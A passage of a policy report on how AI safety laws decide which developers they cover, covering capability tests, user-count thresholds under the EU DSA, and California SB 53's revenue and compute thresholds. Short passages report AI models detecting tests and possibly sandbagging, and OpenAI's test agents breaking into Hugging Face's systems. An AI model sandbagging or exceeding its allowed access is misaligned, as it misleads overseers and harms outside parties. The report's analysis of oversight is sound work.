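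AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it says it has probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, such as biology. AISI made the estimate before anyone knew whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objecting.

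If a legislature had based its scoping rule on hacking tests and set the threshold at Opus 4.6's level, the rule would have covered Anthropic in February and Z.ai in June, without anyone needing to know Z.ai's revenue or training compute. But duties that begin with a test after release would come too late for an open model, because its developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

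### Deciding who is covered, or what they must do

Late results are a problem for closed models too. OpenAI first judged only that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. It confirmed the rating after more tests, in the same month it began releasing the model. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring tests on partly trained versions, or by basing a developer's duties for one model on the results for its previous model. Neither would help with a new company whose first model turned out to be dangerous, since the company would have no duties until training was over. If another rule already covers the company, its basic duties apply from the start, and a test before release is early enough to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards or a restricted list of customers.

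A developer that expects a bad score may also prefer not to test. A legislature can't sensibly require testing from every student who trains a model, so it would need another rule to pick out the developers that must test, and that rule would then be the law's real scoping threshold. A presumption that untested models are dangerous would need such a rule too. A law that identifies companies by other means can order them to test, and the regulator knows whom to ask for the results.

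Covered developers still have a reason to want low scores. Koessler and her co-authors object that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, and the same objection applies to test scores. But a covered developer that managed to lower its scores artificially would avoid the heavier safeguards and still have to report incidents, whereas under a test-based scoping rule it would avoid all the law's requirements.

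Some models behave differently when they detect a test, which can distort the results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's newsletter review of OpenAI's safety report, quotes the company as reporting more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Scores on the tests for OpenAI's High level in biology had slipped slightly, and thezvi worries, without direct evidence, about sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. In its August report, Anthropic says one limit of its risk assessment is that its models may notice tests more often than it believes.

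This problem mainly affects low scores. A model can hide an ability, but it can't fake breaking into Zero Energy, so a high score is good evidence of danger as long as the answers hadn't leaked into the training data. A low score is weak evidence of safety, yet a test-based scoping rule would use it to release developers from every duty. A trigger for extra safeguards mostly acts on the more reliable high scores. It can still fail badly if a model sandbags and its developer releases it without the protection it needs, but the developer would remain regulated.

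Immature standards are also a bigger problem for a scoping rule, because it needs one test for every developer. A developer that is already covered can use its own thresholds for now, provided it publishes them, as SB 53 requires of large developers, so that outsiders can criticise them. Bommasani and colleagues hope that companies' safety frameworks will lead to agreement on which risks to track and how to measure them, with third-party auditors keeping the competition fair. They also hope that pre-release testing by the American and British institutes will help. AISI has already run the same hacking tasks on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, so a common test for hacking looks feasible. The table of declared levels suggests that agreement on other risks is much further off.

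Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar division of labour on November 30, 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would test new frontier models under his plan, and regulators could block a release if they found the risk unacceptable. The tests would apply to companies that the law already covered, which the framework Anthropic published in June would identify by compute together with revenue or research spending.

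Tests could still help decide which developers a law covers if a high score could add a developer but a low score could never exempt one. This approach suits open-weight models best, because a regulator can test them without the developer's cooperation. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten runs on each would cost less than $500 in computing. Most of the money would go to building the range and paying people who know how to use it.

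## Thresholds based on deployment reach

A model's score on a hacking test does not depend on how many people use the model. But some harms, such as those from false answers about an election, depend heavily on the number of users, so a legislator worried about them may prefer to measure what happens after release. Impact-level thresholds do this, and can be based on either how much a model is used or how it is used.

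### How many people, and for what

Deployment reach is how much a model is used. A regulator could measure it by monthly users, downloads, or the number of businesses that build products on the model, and the same model can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, a developer might sell a model only to five banks, whose apps use it to answer questions from 30 million people. Five customers is far fewer than the 10,000 registered business users that EU regulators can take into account under the AI Act.

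Kind of use means the setting in which people use a model and the decisions that depend on it. Bommasani and colleagues name employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice, where a decision can change the course of someone's life. Newsom raised kind of use when he complained that SB 1047 did not account for high-risk settings.

A threshold based on user numbers can cover a fairly harmless model and miss one that does more harm. Suppose 300 caseworkers at a state agency use a model to decide which of 400,000 unemployment claims a year to refuse, while 50 million people use another model to add cartoon ears to their photos. A threshold of 45 million users would cover the photo model and miss the benefits model. The benefits model's user count would include the caseworkers but not the claimants, even though 8,000 people a year would lose money they are owed if it wrongly refused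 2 percent of claims.

Counting everyone a model's decisions affect would be fairer, but 400,000 people is still less than a hundredth of 50 million. A legislator who wants to cover benefit claims has to name that setting in the law. The European Commission took this approach in a proposal for protecting children online. According to the National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* (2026), the proposal would put duties on AI companions and general conversational chatbots but leave out specialised ones, such as some customer-service bots. Small firms wouldn't generally be exempt, although some monitoring duties wouldn't apply to them, so a companion app with 2,000 users could be covered.

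### How the EU counts to 45 million

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That threshold was set at 10 percent of the EU's population, according to the adopted text published by the Council of the EU. The same share of California's roughly 39 million people would be about 3.9 million.

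The DSA counts users as "active recipients", which includes anyone who engages with the service at least once in the period, even if they only look at a page or listen to a recording. They don't need an account. Someone who uses both the website and the app should count once where possible. Providers may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking of people. For a search engine, people who view the results count, but owners of the websites it indexes don't.

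Providers have to publish new user figures at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *DSA* page on large platforms. Each figure is a six-month average, which prevents a single busy month from pushing a service over the threshold but understates the reach of a fast-growing service. A service that has 30 million users in January and gains 6 million a month will have 60 million by June, when its average first reaches 45 million. Regulators can ask for more frequent reports from services that may be growing this way, and the DSA treats high turnover or market value as a warning sign. Revenue may therefore be a reasonable early sign of how many people will soon use a service.

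A provider has four months to comply after the Commission designates its service as very large. It must assess the risks the service poses to society at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The provider must also take steps to reduce these risks, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026), fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue, and the Commission can revoke the designation of a service that stays below 45 million users for a year.

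### ChatGPT's designation

One AI chatbot, ChatGPT, has crossed this threshold. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, based on the user numbers OpenAI had declared. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

ChatGPT had passed the threshold long before it was designated. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* (2025) gives OpenAI's count as 11.2 million at the end of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. Designation came ten months after that report, when OpenAI's count had risen to 159.1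 million, and the duties will apply about fourteen months after it.

Some of that delay arose because the DSA has no category for chatbots. In October 2025, Agence Europe still treated ChatGPT's inclusion as hypothetical because the chatbot wasn't strictly a search service. The Commission eventually called it a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. A law written for AI models could avoid that argument, but legislators would still have to decide which uses to count.

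That decision matters because the user figure on OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page covers only people who use ChatGPT's search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call them "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users. ChatGPT may answer a question about chest pain without searching the web, and bad advice would do the same harm either way. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine, but they say it remains to be seen whether the Commission will designate that function separately.

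The same question has arisen over Grok, the social network X's chatbot. The Commission had already designated X when, in late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexual images from photographs of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026. X's user numbers brought it under the strictest duties, but X still chose which products its risk reports covered.

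Other companies have written more about AI. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, find that companies now consider generative AI across all the harms they assess. Google, for example, added the risk that people thinking about suicide turn to AI. Scott and Jahangir caution that these reports don't show whether the companies are keeping anyone safe.

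### Why reach suits society-wide harms

Bommasani and colleagues think impact thresholds suit laws meant to limit harm from wide deployment. Even a small fault can cause a lot of harm if enough people encounter it. Suppose one user in a hundred asks a chatbot where or when to vote, and one answer in a hundred is wrong. A chatbot with 159 million users would give wrong voting information to about 15,900 people, compared with ten people if it had 100,000 users.

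Training compute and test scores would be identical in the two cases. A reach threshold also stays useful when developers learn to train good models with less compute. A small model distilled from a larger one would be covered once it had 45 million users, no matter how little compute its training used.

The fact that reach is determined late is also less of a problem for harms of this kind. If harm builds up gradually with use, a duty that begins after release can still prevent much of it. A fourteen-month delay is harder to defend, since an election may take place in that time.

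### One website, three counts

A dispute over the adult video site Stripchat suggests that counting users is not necessarily simpler than measuring hacking skill. Its owner, Technius, reported about 31 million monthly users in the EU in 2023. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Technius had removed duplicate visitors and then cut the total by 49 percent to exclude people who left after viewing one page. The Commission rejected the 49 percent cut because it thought the earlier steps had already excluded enough of these visitors, and it designated the site on a count of about 62 million. In 2024 Technius changed its method and arrived at about 37 million for the same period.

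Two of the three counts are below 45 million and one is well above it. On October 14, 2026, the EU's General Court upheld the designation. It held that the Commission had to decide on the data it had at the time, so the later figure of 37 million made no difference. It also found the law clear enough, even though it prescribes no counting method and so leaves companies some freedom to choose their own. The ruling could be appealed until late December.

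Small counting errors can also determine whether a company is covered. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, had estimated 46.6 million users, so an overcount of only 4 percent would have wrongly put it over the threshold. Companies count their own users under the DSA, much as employers decide for themselves whether New York City's hiring law covers them. But under the DSA, the Commission can see the companies' figures and challenge them, as it did with Stripchat.

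### Counting the use of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't count the people who run copies on their own machines. Bommasani and colleagues say that other ways of monitoring the market may therefore be necessary, but they don't design any. The most obvious sources of data are the websites that distribute models and the cloud companies that host them, and a legislature would probably have to require both to report.

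Distributors such as Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, can count downloads, but these counts don't reliably measure how many people use a model. A company might download a model once and serve 5 million customers with it, while a badly configured server might download the same file a thousand times a day without serving any users. People also modify open models and share the results under new names. A full count would have to include these versions, which would require tracing each one to its original model.

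Cloud companies that sell access to a particular open model have better information, because they know which model each customer is paying for. But adding their figures together could count the same person more than once. Suppose three hosts report 20 million, 15 million and 10 million users of the same model. The total could be anywhere from 20 million, if everyone at the two smaller hosts also uses the largest, to 45 million, if no one uses more than one host. Finding the true number would mean matching people's identities across companies, and the DSA does not require even a single provider to track individuals.

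The hosts may not know how many people use a model. If a host's customer is a homework app, the host sees the app's requests but has to ask the app's developer how many pupils sent them. Companies that only rent out machines may not know which model is running, and someone running a model on a laptop at home reports to nobody. Since most of these gaps leave out real use, a careful count of an open model's users will usually be too low. It could prove that a model had crossed a threshold, but it would be weak evidence that a model had stayed below one.

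The developer of an open-weight model could also do little if the model crossed the threshold, because it cannot control copies that people have already downloaded. A host with 20 million users can refuse requests or withdraw the model from its service. For open-weight models, it therefore makes more sense to apply a reach threshold to the services that run them, as the DSA already does by counting the users of a service.

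### Harm without many users

Some severe harms can occur without a wide release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. Because this happened during the developer's internal testing, a threshold based on the number of customers could not have identified the danger beforehand.

The same is true of a model whose weights a thief copies before release, or one that a developer gives to a few customers, one of whom wants to make a pathogen. If the large services refuse to help people plan attacks, those people will look for a small one that doesn't, and a reach threshold would leave that service with the lightest duties. Defenders of reach could argue that more users mean more malicious ones. If one person in ten million would use a chatbot to plan an attack, a service with 159 million users would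 have about 16 such people and a service with a million would probably have none. But that estimate assumes that they are as common among the users of small services as among those of large ones.

Reach is the right measure when harm grows roughly in proportion to use, as with false information about voting or a chatbot's effects on its users' mental health. For decisions about jobs, benefits or bail, legislators should look at the kind of use rather than reach, and probably regulate the organisation making the decision as well as the model's developer. Reach is also a poor way to choose which developers must guard against pathogens, large cyberattacks or models that act outside their developers' control. A law aimed at those dangers, as SB 53 is, needs a threshold that a developer can cross before it has any users. Legislators could still use reach to add duties later, such as reporting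 on a model's effects on elections once millions of people rely on it.

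## How SB 53 came to add a revenue threshold

From July 2025 onwards, every version of SB 53 defined a frontier model using the same training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and none counted a model's users. In early July, a company's revenue did not affect its duties. By the middle of the month, the bill applied only to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. By early September, legislators had raised that threshold to $500 million and given lighter duties to frontier developers below it.

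### Compute alone

Senator Wiener extensively amended the bill on July 8, three weeks after the working group published its final report. Trade associations wrote to him four days later, and the issues they raised included the duties to publish a safety protocol, report on each new model and report incidents.

The amended bill applied to a "large developer", which it defined as anyone, regardless of company size, who had trained or begun to train at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasted this with SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, a similar New York bill, which both added a dollar figure for the cost of training.

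The July 8 text included an argument against a revenue threshold. One of its findings, the statements of fact that open a bill, was that the compute threshold "captures only highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars on foundation models. That was probably too confident. Heim and Koessler had estimated the computing cost of one training run at that threshold at about $70 million. Salaries, experiments and failed runs add a lot to that, but the price of computing keeps falling, so a company with modest resources could eventually reach the threshold.

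The text also let the Attorney General replace the definition by regulation from January 1, 2027, and revise it every year afterwards. In one passage of its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a requirement, but the bill provided that the Attorney General "may" adopt regulations. Another California Legislature analysis also treats it as optional. If the Attorney General did nothing, the original definition would stay in force.

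The committee expected that the Attorney General could switch the definition from training compute to a measure of model capabilities or money. But any new definition had to apply to "well-resourced large developers" at the frontier, so it couldn't have covered a small company with a dangerous model.

### A hundred million dollars

The committee heard the bill on July 16, and Wiener agreed to amendments that its staff had written up for the hearing. One of them added a second condition to the definition of a large developer, requiring gross revenue above $100 million in the preceding calendar year.

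The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons for the change. In discussing scope, it noted that the working group considered compute an imperfect basis for a law, and quoted the group's view that a compute threshold may work best as an initial filter. It then wrote that Wiener had agreed to a second threshold "in response to these concerns". In the summary at the top of the same document, it said the purpose was to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

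The aim of sparing start-ups explains the amendment much better than the working group's reasoning does. The group wanted a filter that would pick out models for closer examination. A revenue condition exempts developers that earn too little, whatever their models can do, and doesn't lead to closer examination of any model. But revenue is a sensible measure for sparing young companies, and Bommasani and colleagues had suggested it for that purpose.

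The committee took its $100 million threshold from industry, describing it as "recently referenced by Anthropic", whose transparency proposal had appeared nine days before the hearing. Anthropic had paired that figure with a second one, about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The committee used only the revenue figure and did not explain why. The omission makes no difference for most big companies, but it excludes a laboratory with $20 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending, like the hypothetical one compared earlier with a retailer. Anthropic's two figures would have covered that laboratory if meeting either one were enough.

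The enacted law omits the finding that 10^26 operations captures only highly resourced developers. The committee's amendments reletter the findings that came after it, so they seem to have removed it. Once the bill had a revenue condition, legislators no longer needed to claim that a compute threshold alone would cover only rich companies.

The committee's explanation of compute mistakenly described large developers as those with access to 10^26 floating-point operations per second. That is a speed, whereas the bill's threshold is a total number of operations. A cluster with that speed would be a million times faster than the ones SB 1047 meant to regulate, and it would finish a run at SB 53's threshold in one second. The bill's wording was correct, so the error had no legal effect, but it can't have helped members judge how many companies the bill would cover.

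The committee approved the amended bill with no votes against. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025), a legislative tracker, lists the vote as 9 to 0, while the committee's later analysis lists it as 10 to 0. The new text was printed on July 17.

### What each side said about scope in July

Supporters defended the bill as it stood before the revenue condition was added. Wiener told the committee that the bill covered companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the most advanced models. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote with other groups that the bill would impose "no burden on smaller companies" because it applied only to developers using more than 10^26 operations. If so, the committee's amendment would have exempted almost no companies.

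The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected to the bill's "arbitrary" threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The July 8 text had no such threshold, but SB 1047 did, and the association may have carried its objection over from the year before. Its wider argument also applies to a compute threshold. It warned that the law would cover developers of harmless systems and could miss smaller models that pose real risks, and it wanted a threshold that reflected what a model can do, where people deploy it and what they use it for.

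In a letter with other technology trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce made the most detailed case that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". It argued that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow. It cited Newsom's veto message on small, specialised models, the working group's example of DeepSeek, and the group's advice to use compute only for screening. It also warned legislators against using spending on computing as a criterion, as SB 1047 had. Four days after the letter, the committee added a different financial condition, a revenue threshold.

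These groups' argument about compute was sound, but they didn't offer a workable replacement. Neither letter proposed a specific test for identifying risky models, and evaluators had not agreed on one. The Chamber of Commerce and its partners suggested that the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks, which would have meant waiting for others to write them.

They also complained that the Attorney General could not add smaller developers without a new law, which would keep the bill tied to company size. But they opposed giving the office "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was covered, partly because it lacked expertise in the subject. They raised a yearly review by a legislative committee as one alternative.

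### Five hundred million dollars, and two tiers

Legislators amended the bill again on September 2 and September 5. These changes sent it back to the privacy committee, whose chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told members on September 11 that the Assembly had substantially amended it on the floor since their July hearing (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025, transcript). The Assembly passed the bill the next day.

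For that hearing the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They had dropped independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Four of the changes affected scope:

- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
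- Models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer fell outside the bill, even if a covered company had made them.
- Frontier developers below the revenue threshold had to publish only a simpler report on each new model.
- The Attorney General lost the power to redefine who was covered, and the Department of Technology would advise the Legislature instead.

The September text also counted the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The July definition had counted only the revenue of the person who trained the model, so a developer could have stayed below the threshold by selling through a sister company.

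The new structure was narrower for only some developers. The table shows how the successive texts would have treated three developers that have each trained a model above 10^26 operations. "Basic duties" means publishing simple facts about each new frontier model, reporting serious incidents, making no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and following whistleblower protection rules.

| Revenue in the preceding year | July 8 text | After the July 16 amendments | September 5 text |
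|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | All duties | None | Basic duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| $2 billion | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The developer with $300 million in revenue gained the most from the September changes. The September text put some duties back on the developer with $20 million, which the committee's revenue condition had exempted completely in July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the tiers as a way to put stricter duties on better-resourced developers while keeping a baseline for every frontier developer.

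The two tiers are also closer to the working group's idea of a filter than the July version was. Compute alone now brings a company under light duties, and a company must also exceed a revenue threshold to come under heavy ones. The working group had advised against using compute alone, but that advice makes most sense as a warning about heavy duties, since the group itself thought compute could serve as a screen. SB 53 does depart from the group's idea after the screen, where it tests developers' revenue instead of subjecting them to greater scrutiny, as the group had imagined.

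It's much harder to explain why legislators chose $500 million. The committee's analysis doesn't identify who asked for that figure or give a reason for preferring it to $200 million or $1 billion. A separate California Legislature analysis lists the increase in the same words, without explanation. The increase also doesn't match what the main opponents, the Chamber of Commerce and its partners, had asked for in writing. They wanted coverage to depend on risk so that the law would reach small companies with dangerous models, but a higher revenue threshold makes those companies less likely to face the full duties.

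Their September letter repeated the complaint, this time quoting at length the working group's caution against "generic developer-level thresholds". They told the committee that the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "only if" their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. By then this was wrong, because the lower tier covered developers of such models regardless of revenue. The bill's text had been in print for less than a week, and the committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Some of the stated views on the final scope therefore refer to an earlier draft.

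The increase may have addressed concerns that opponents raised in private, or the complaint in their letters about compliance costs, but it didn't address their stated objection to using company size.

Anthropic supported the September version, though it had not been a registered supporter in July, when the committee borrowed its figure. Its letter praised the bill for focusing on large companies and exempting smaller ones that are "less likely to develop powerful models". That is a reasonable argument for the compute threshold but not for the revenue threshold, which only separates companies that have already trained a frontier model or started to. Such a company may be small, but it is clearly likely to develop a powerful model. The better argument for exempting it is that paperwork costs a small company proportionally more.

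### Capability thresholds as something to publish

Legislators also had a place for evaluated risk. It affects what large developers must do, and has never affected which companies the law covers.

Evaluated risk came closest to deciding scope in the July 8 text. That version attached its duties to the company, so a developer with one model above 10^26 operations and ten small ones had duties covering all eleven. The developer could leave out of its safety protocol any models it assessed as posing no material catastrophic risk, if it explained how it made those exclusions, but this did not exempt the company from the law. The Chamber of Commerce and its partners disliked having to justify each exclusion. The September text removed the problem by applying only to models above the compute threshold, so compute now determines which models are covered as well as which companies.

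The July 16 amendments introduced capability thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noticed two examples in the working group's report. Google had written that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Each company was comparing its models with a level of ability it had set itself. The committee reasoned that if developers had to publish these levels, outside experts could test the models against them and check the companies' claims.

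The amendments therefore required each large developer to publish its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it would tell whether a model had reached one, and what it would do if a model had. The developer's report on each new model had to state whether the model had reached any of these thresholds. A model reaching a threshold for the first time also counted as a critical safety incident, which the developer had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days.

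The version of SB 53 enacted in September 2025 kept only part of this. It requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards based on the results. They must comply with the framework and summarise the results of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a collection of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and reaching a threshold is no longer one of them.

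The difference would have mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. Under the July amendments, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report this to the Attorney General, whether or not it planned to release the model. Under the enacted law, the rating alone does not require a report. The public learns about the assessment when the company releases the model, and the Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

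Frontier developers with less revenue do not have to set capability thresholds. If the hypothetical laboratory with $20 million in revenue trained a model that could break into well-defended networks, it would have to publish the model's release date and supported languages, but it would not have to publish any test of the model's hacking skill.

Still, a large frontier developer remains covered even if its models score low on tests, whereas a scoping rule based on those tests would have exempted it from the whole law.

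Deployment reach has an even smaller role. The committee's July analysis quoted the working group's summary of the EU rules, which let regulators consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, but no version of the bill used a similar measure. The enacted law requires frontier developers to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but a developer's status doesn't depend on how many users it has, and it can be covered before it has released anything.

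### What came from the working group

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in July that the bill incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" of the working group. By September it said the bill incorporated "some of the Working Group's recommendations", which is more accurate, at least for scope.

The compute threshold predated the working group. Wiener had used the same number in SB 1047, and the committee named that bill, the EU's AI Act and the group's report as inspirations. The committee used the report to justify the revenue threshold, but little else about that threshold came from the report. It quoted the report's doubts about compute and left out its caution against generic measures of company size. It isn't clear whether the staff overlooked the caution or thought it didn't apply. When opponents quoted it in September, the committee printed their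 letter without replying to the point.

The compute condition partly answers the working group's objection, since it keeps out big firms from other industries. But it does not bring in small developers of influential models, and annual gross revenue is the kind of customary measure the working group had in mind.

The law follows the report most clearly in its rules for changing the definitions. The working group had proposed three practical tests for a threshold, and the law includes all three as factors to weigh when officials recommend a revision.

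| Working group's test | Matter to weigh under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Determination time | Whether a person can tell, before starting to train or deploy a model, that a definition will cover them, with earlier answers preferred |
| Measurability | How complex it is to work out who or what is covered, with simpler answers preferred |
| External verifiability | Whether parties other than the developer can verify coverage |

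The three tests and the three factors appear in the same order, and "external verifiability" is the group's own term. The middle pair matches more loosely, because measurability includes whether experts agree on a method, and a calculation can be simple even when they disagree about it. All three factors were in the July 8 text, drafted within three weeks of the final report, and the Secure AI Project and its allies told the committee that these were the factors the report described. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Two other items on the list, input from interested groups and similar thresholds elsewhere, don't come from the three tests. In September legislators added an instruction to align with federal definitions where these are consistent with the law's purposes.

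This influence extends only to future revisions. Nothing in the committee's papers suggests that anyone applied the three tests to the revenue threshold before adopting it, though it would probably have done well on them. The tests may even favor the current definitions, since the results of capability evaluations arrive late and are complicated to produce, which would put a rule based on capabilities at a disadvantage. The statute also specifies that the top tier should apply to "well-resourced" developers. Under that instruction, the Department of Technology could recommend replacing revenue with research spending, but it would struggle to justify a test of hacking skill, which doesn't measure a company's resources.

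The bill moved away from the working group on how its thresholds could be updated. Bommasani and colleagues thought it most important to keep some way of changing both the numbers and the metrics. The July text would have let the Attorney General make such changes without a new law, but did not require the office to do so. The September text requires the Department of Technology to study the question every year but gives it no power to make changes, so even adjusting the $500 million figure takes a vote of the Legislature. That change does match the opponents' letters, which had argued that legislators should decide the law's scope.

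Opponents also brought the working group's idea of marginal risk into the bill. The group had advised legislators to concentrate on this risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. In July, the Chamber of Commerce and its partners complained that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk ignored marginal risk. The September text excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This reduces the range of dangers companies have to assess but doesn't affect which companies the law covers.

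LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) dates Newsom's approval to September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The enacted findings acknowledge his objection to that bill, stating that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The July text would have required the Attorney General to warn the Legislature promptly after concluding that such developers might be dangerous. The September amendments kept the finding and removed that duty.

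## Which developers SB 53 covers and which it misses

SB 53's requirements for a company depend on how many operations it used to train its largest model and how much revenue it had last year. Outsiders can often find or guess the revenue, but developers tend to keep the number of operations secret.

### The enacted definitions

The California Legislature wrote the scope of the law into three definitions:

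- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass that threshold.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

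SB 53 covers a developer from the day it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold, though only the developer knows how much compute it intends to use. A developer that abandons such a run at 6 × 10^25 operations has still started training a frontier model, but it has no finished frontier model to report on.

The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only the main run, which would have left out this later work. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then improves it three times, using 1.5 × 10^25 each time, the third update takes the total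 to 1.05 × 10^26. The developer then crosses the threshold without starting another large run.

The rule doesn't mention experiments, failed runs, teacher models or the computing a model uses to answer questions. So a student model trained with 10^25 operations on a larger teacher model's output probably falls outside the rule, even if training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations.

The wording also seems to favor companies that build on other people's models. If a company downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^25, the modified model's training total is 2.5 × 10^26. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and this company used only a fifth of the total. On the most natural reading, the law doesn't cover it. Under SB 1047, the same company would have taken on a developer's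 duties if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million.

An affiliate is anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. The act doesn't define control. The law firm Steptoe thinks affiliates could include major investors. An investor with 60 percent of the votes surely qualifies, but one with 15 percent and a seat on the board could argue that it doesn't.

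None of the three definitions depends on where a developer is based, so on its face the law covers a laboratory in Hangzhou or Paris as well as one in San Francisco. California would find it much harder to enforce the law against a foreign one.

### What each tier has to do

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for managing risk | None | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, review it yearly, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
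| Report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Seven facts: website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
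| Risks from using models internally | None | Send summaries of any assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Don't silence or punish covered employees who report dangers, and tell them their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |
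| Civil penalties under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that most of the obligations apply only to large frontier developers. The penalties section also applies only to them, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no report, or hides an incident, faces no fine under the act. The Attorney General would have to use another law against it. Employees of a smaller developer can still sue over retaliation, and a court can award them legal fees.

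Even that protection may cover few or no employees at a small laboratory, because it applies only to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A smaller developer has no duty to assess catastrophic risk and may not employ anyone to do so.

A developer must publish a report on each model when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for more than development or testing. A developer that trains a very capable model and keeps it for its own use never has to publish the report's seven facts. If its revenue is below the threshold, it also doesn't have to tell the state about risks from internal use.

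### Six invented developers

The table shows how four simple rules and SB 53 would treat six invented developers. "Both" means a law applies only to companies above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and "either" means exceeding one of those figures is enough.

| Developer | Compute alone | Revenue alone | Both | Either | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant: 3 × 10^26 operations, $20 billion revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | All duties |
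| Start-up: 2 × 10^26, $50 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Basic duties |
| Specialist: 4 × 10^25, $50 million, high scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No duties |
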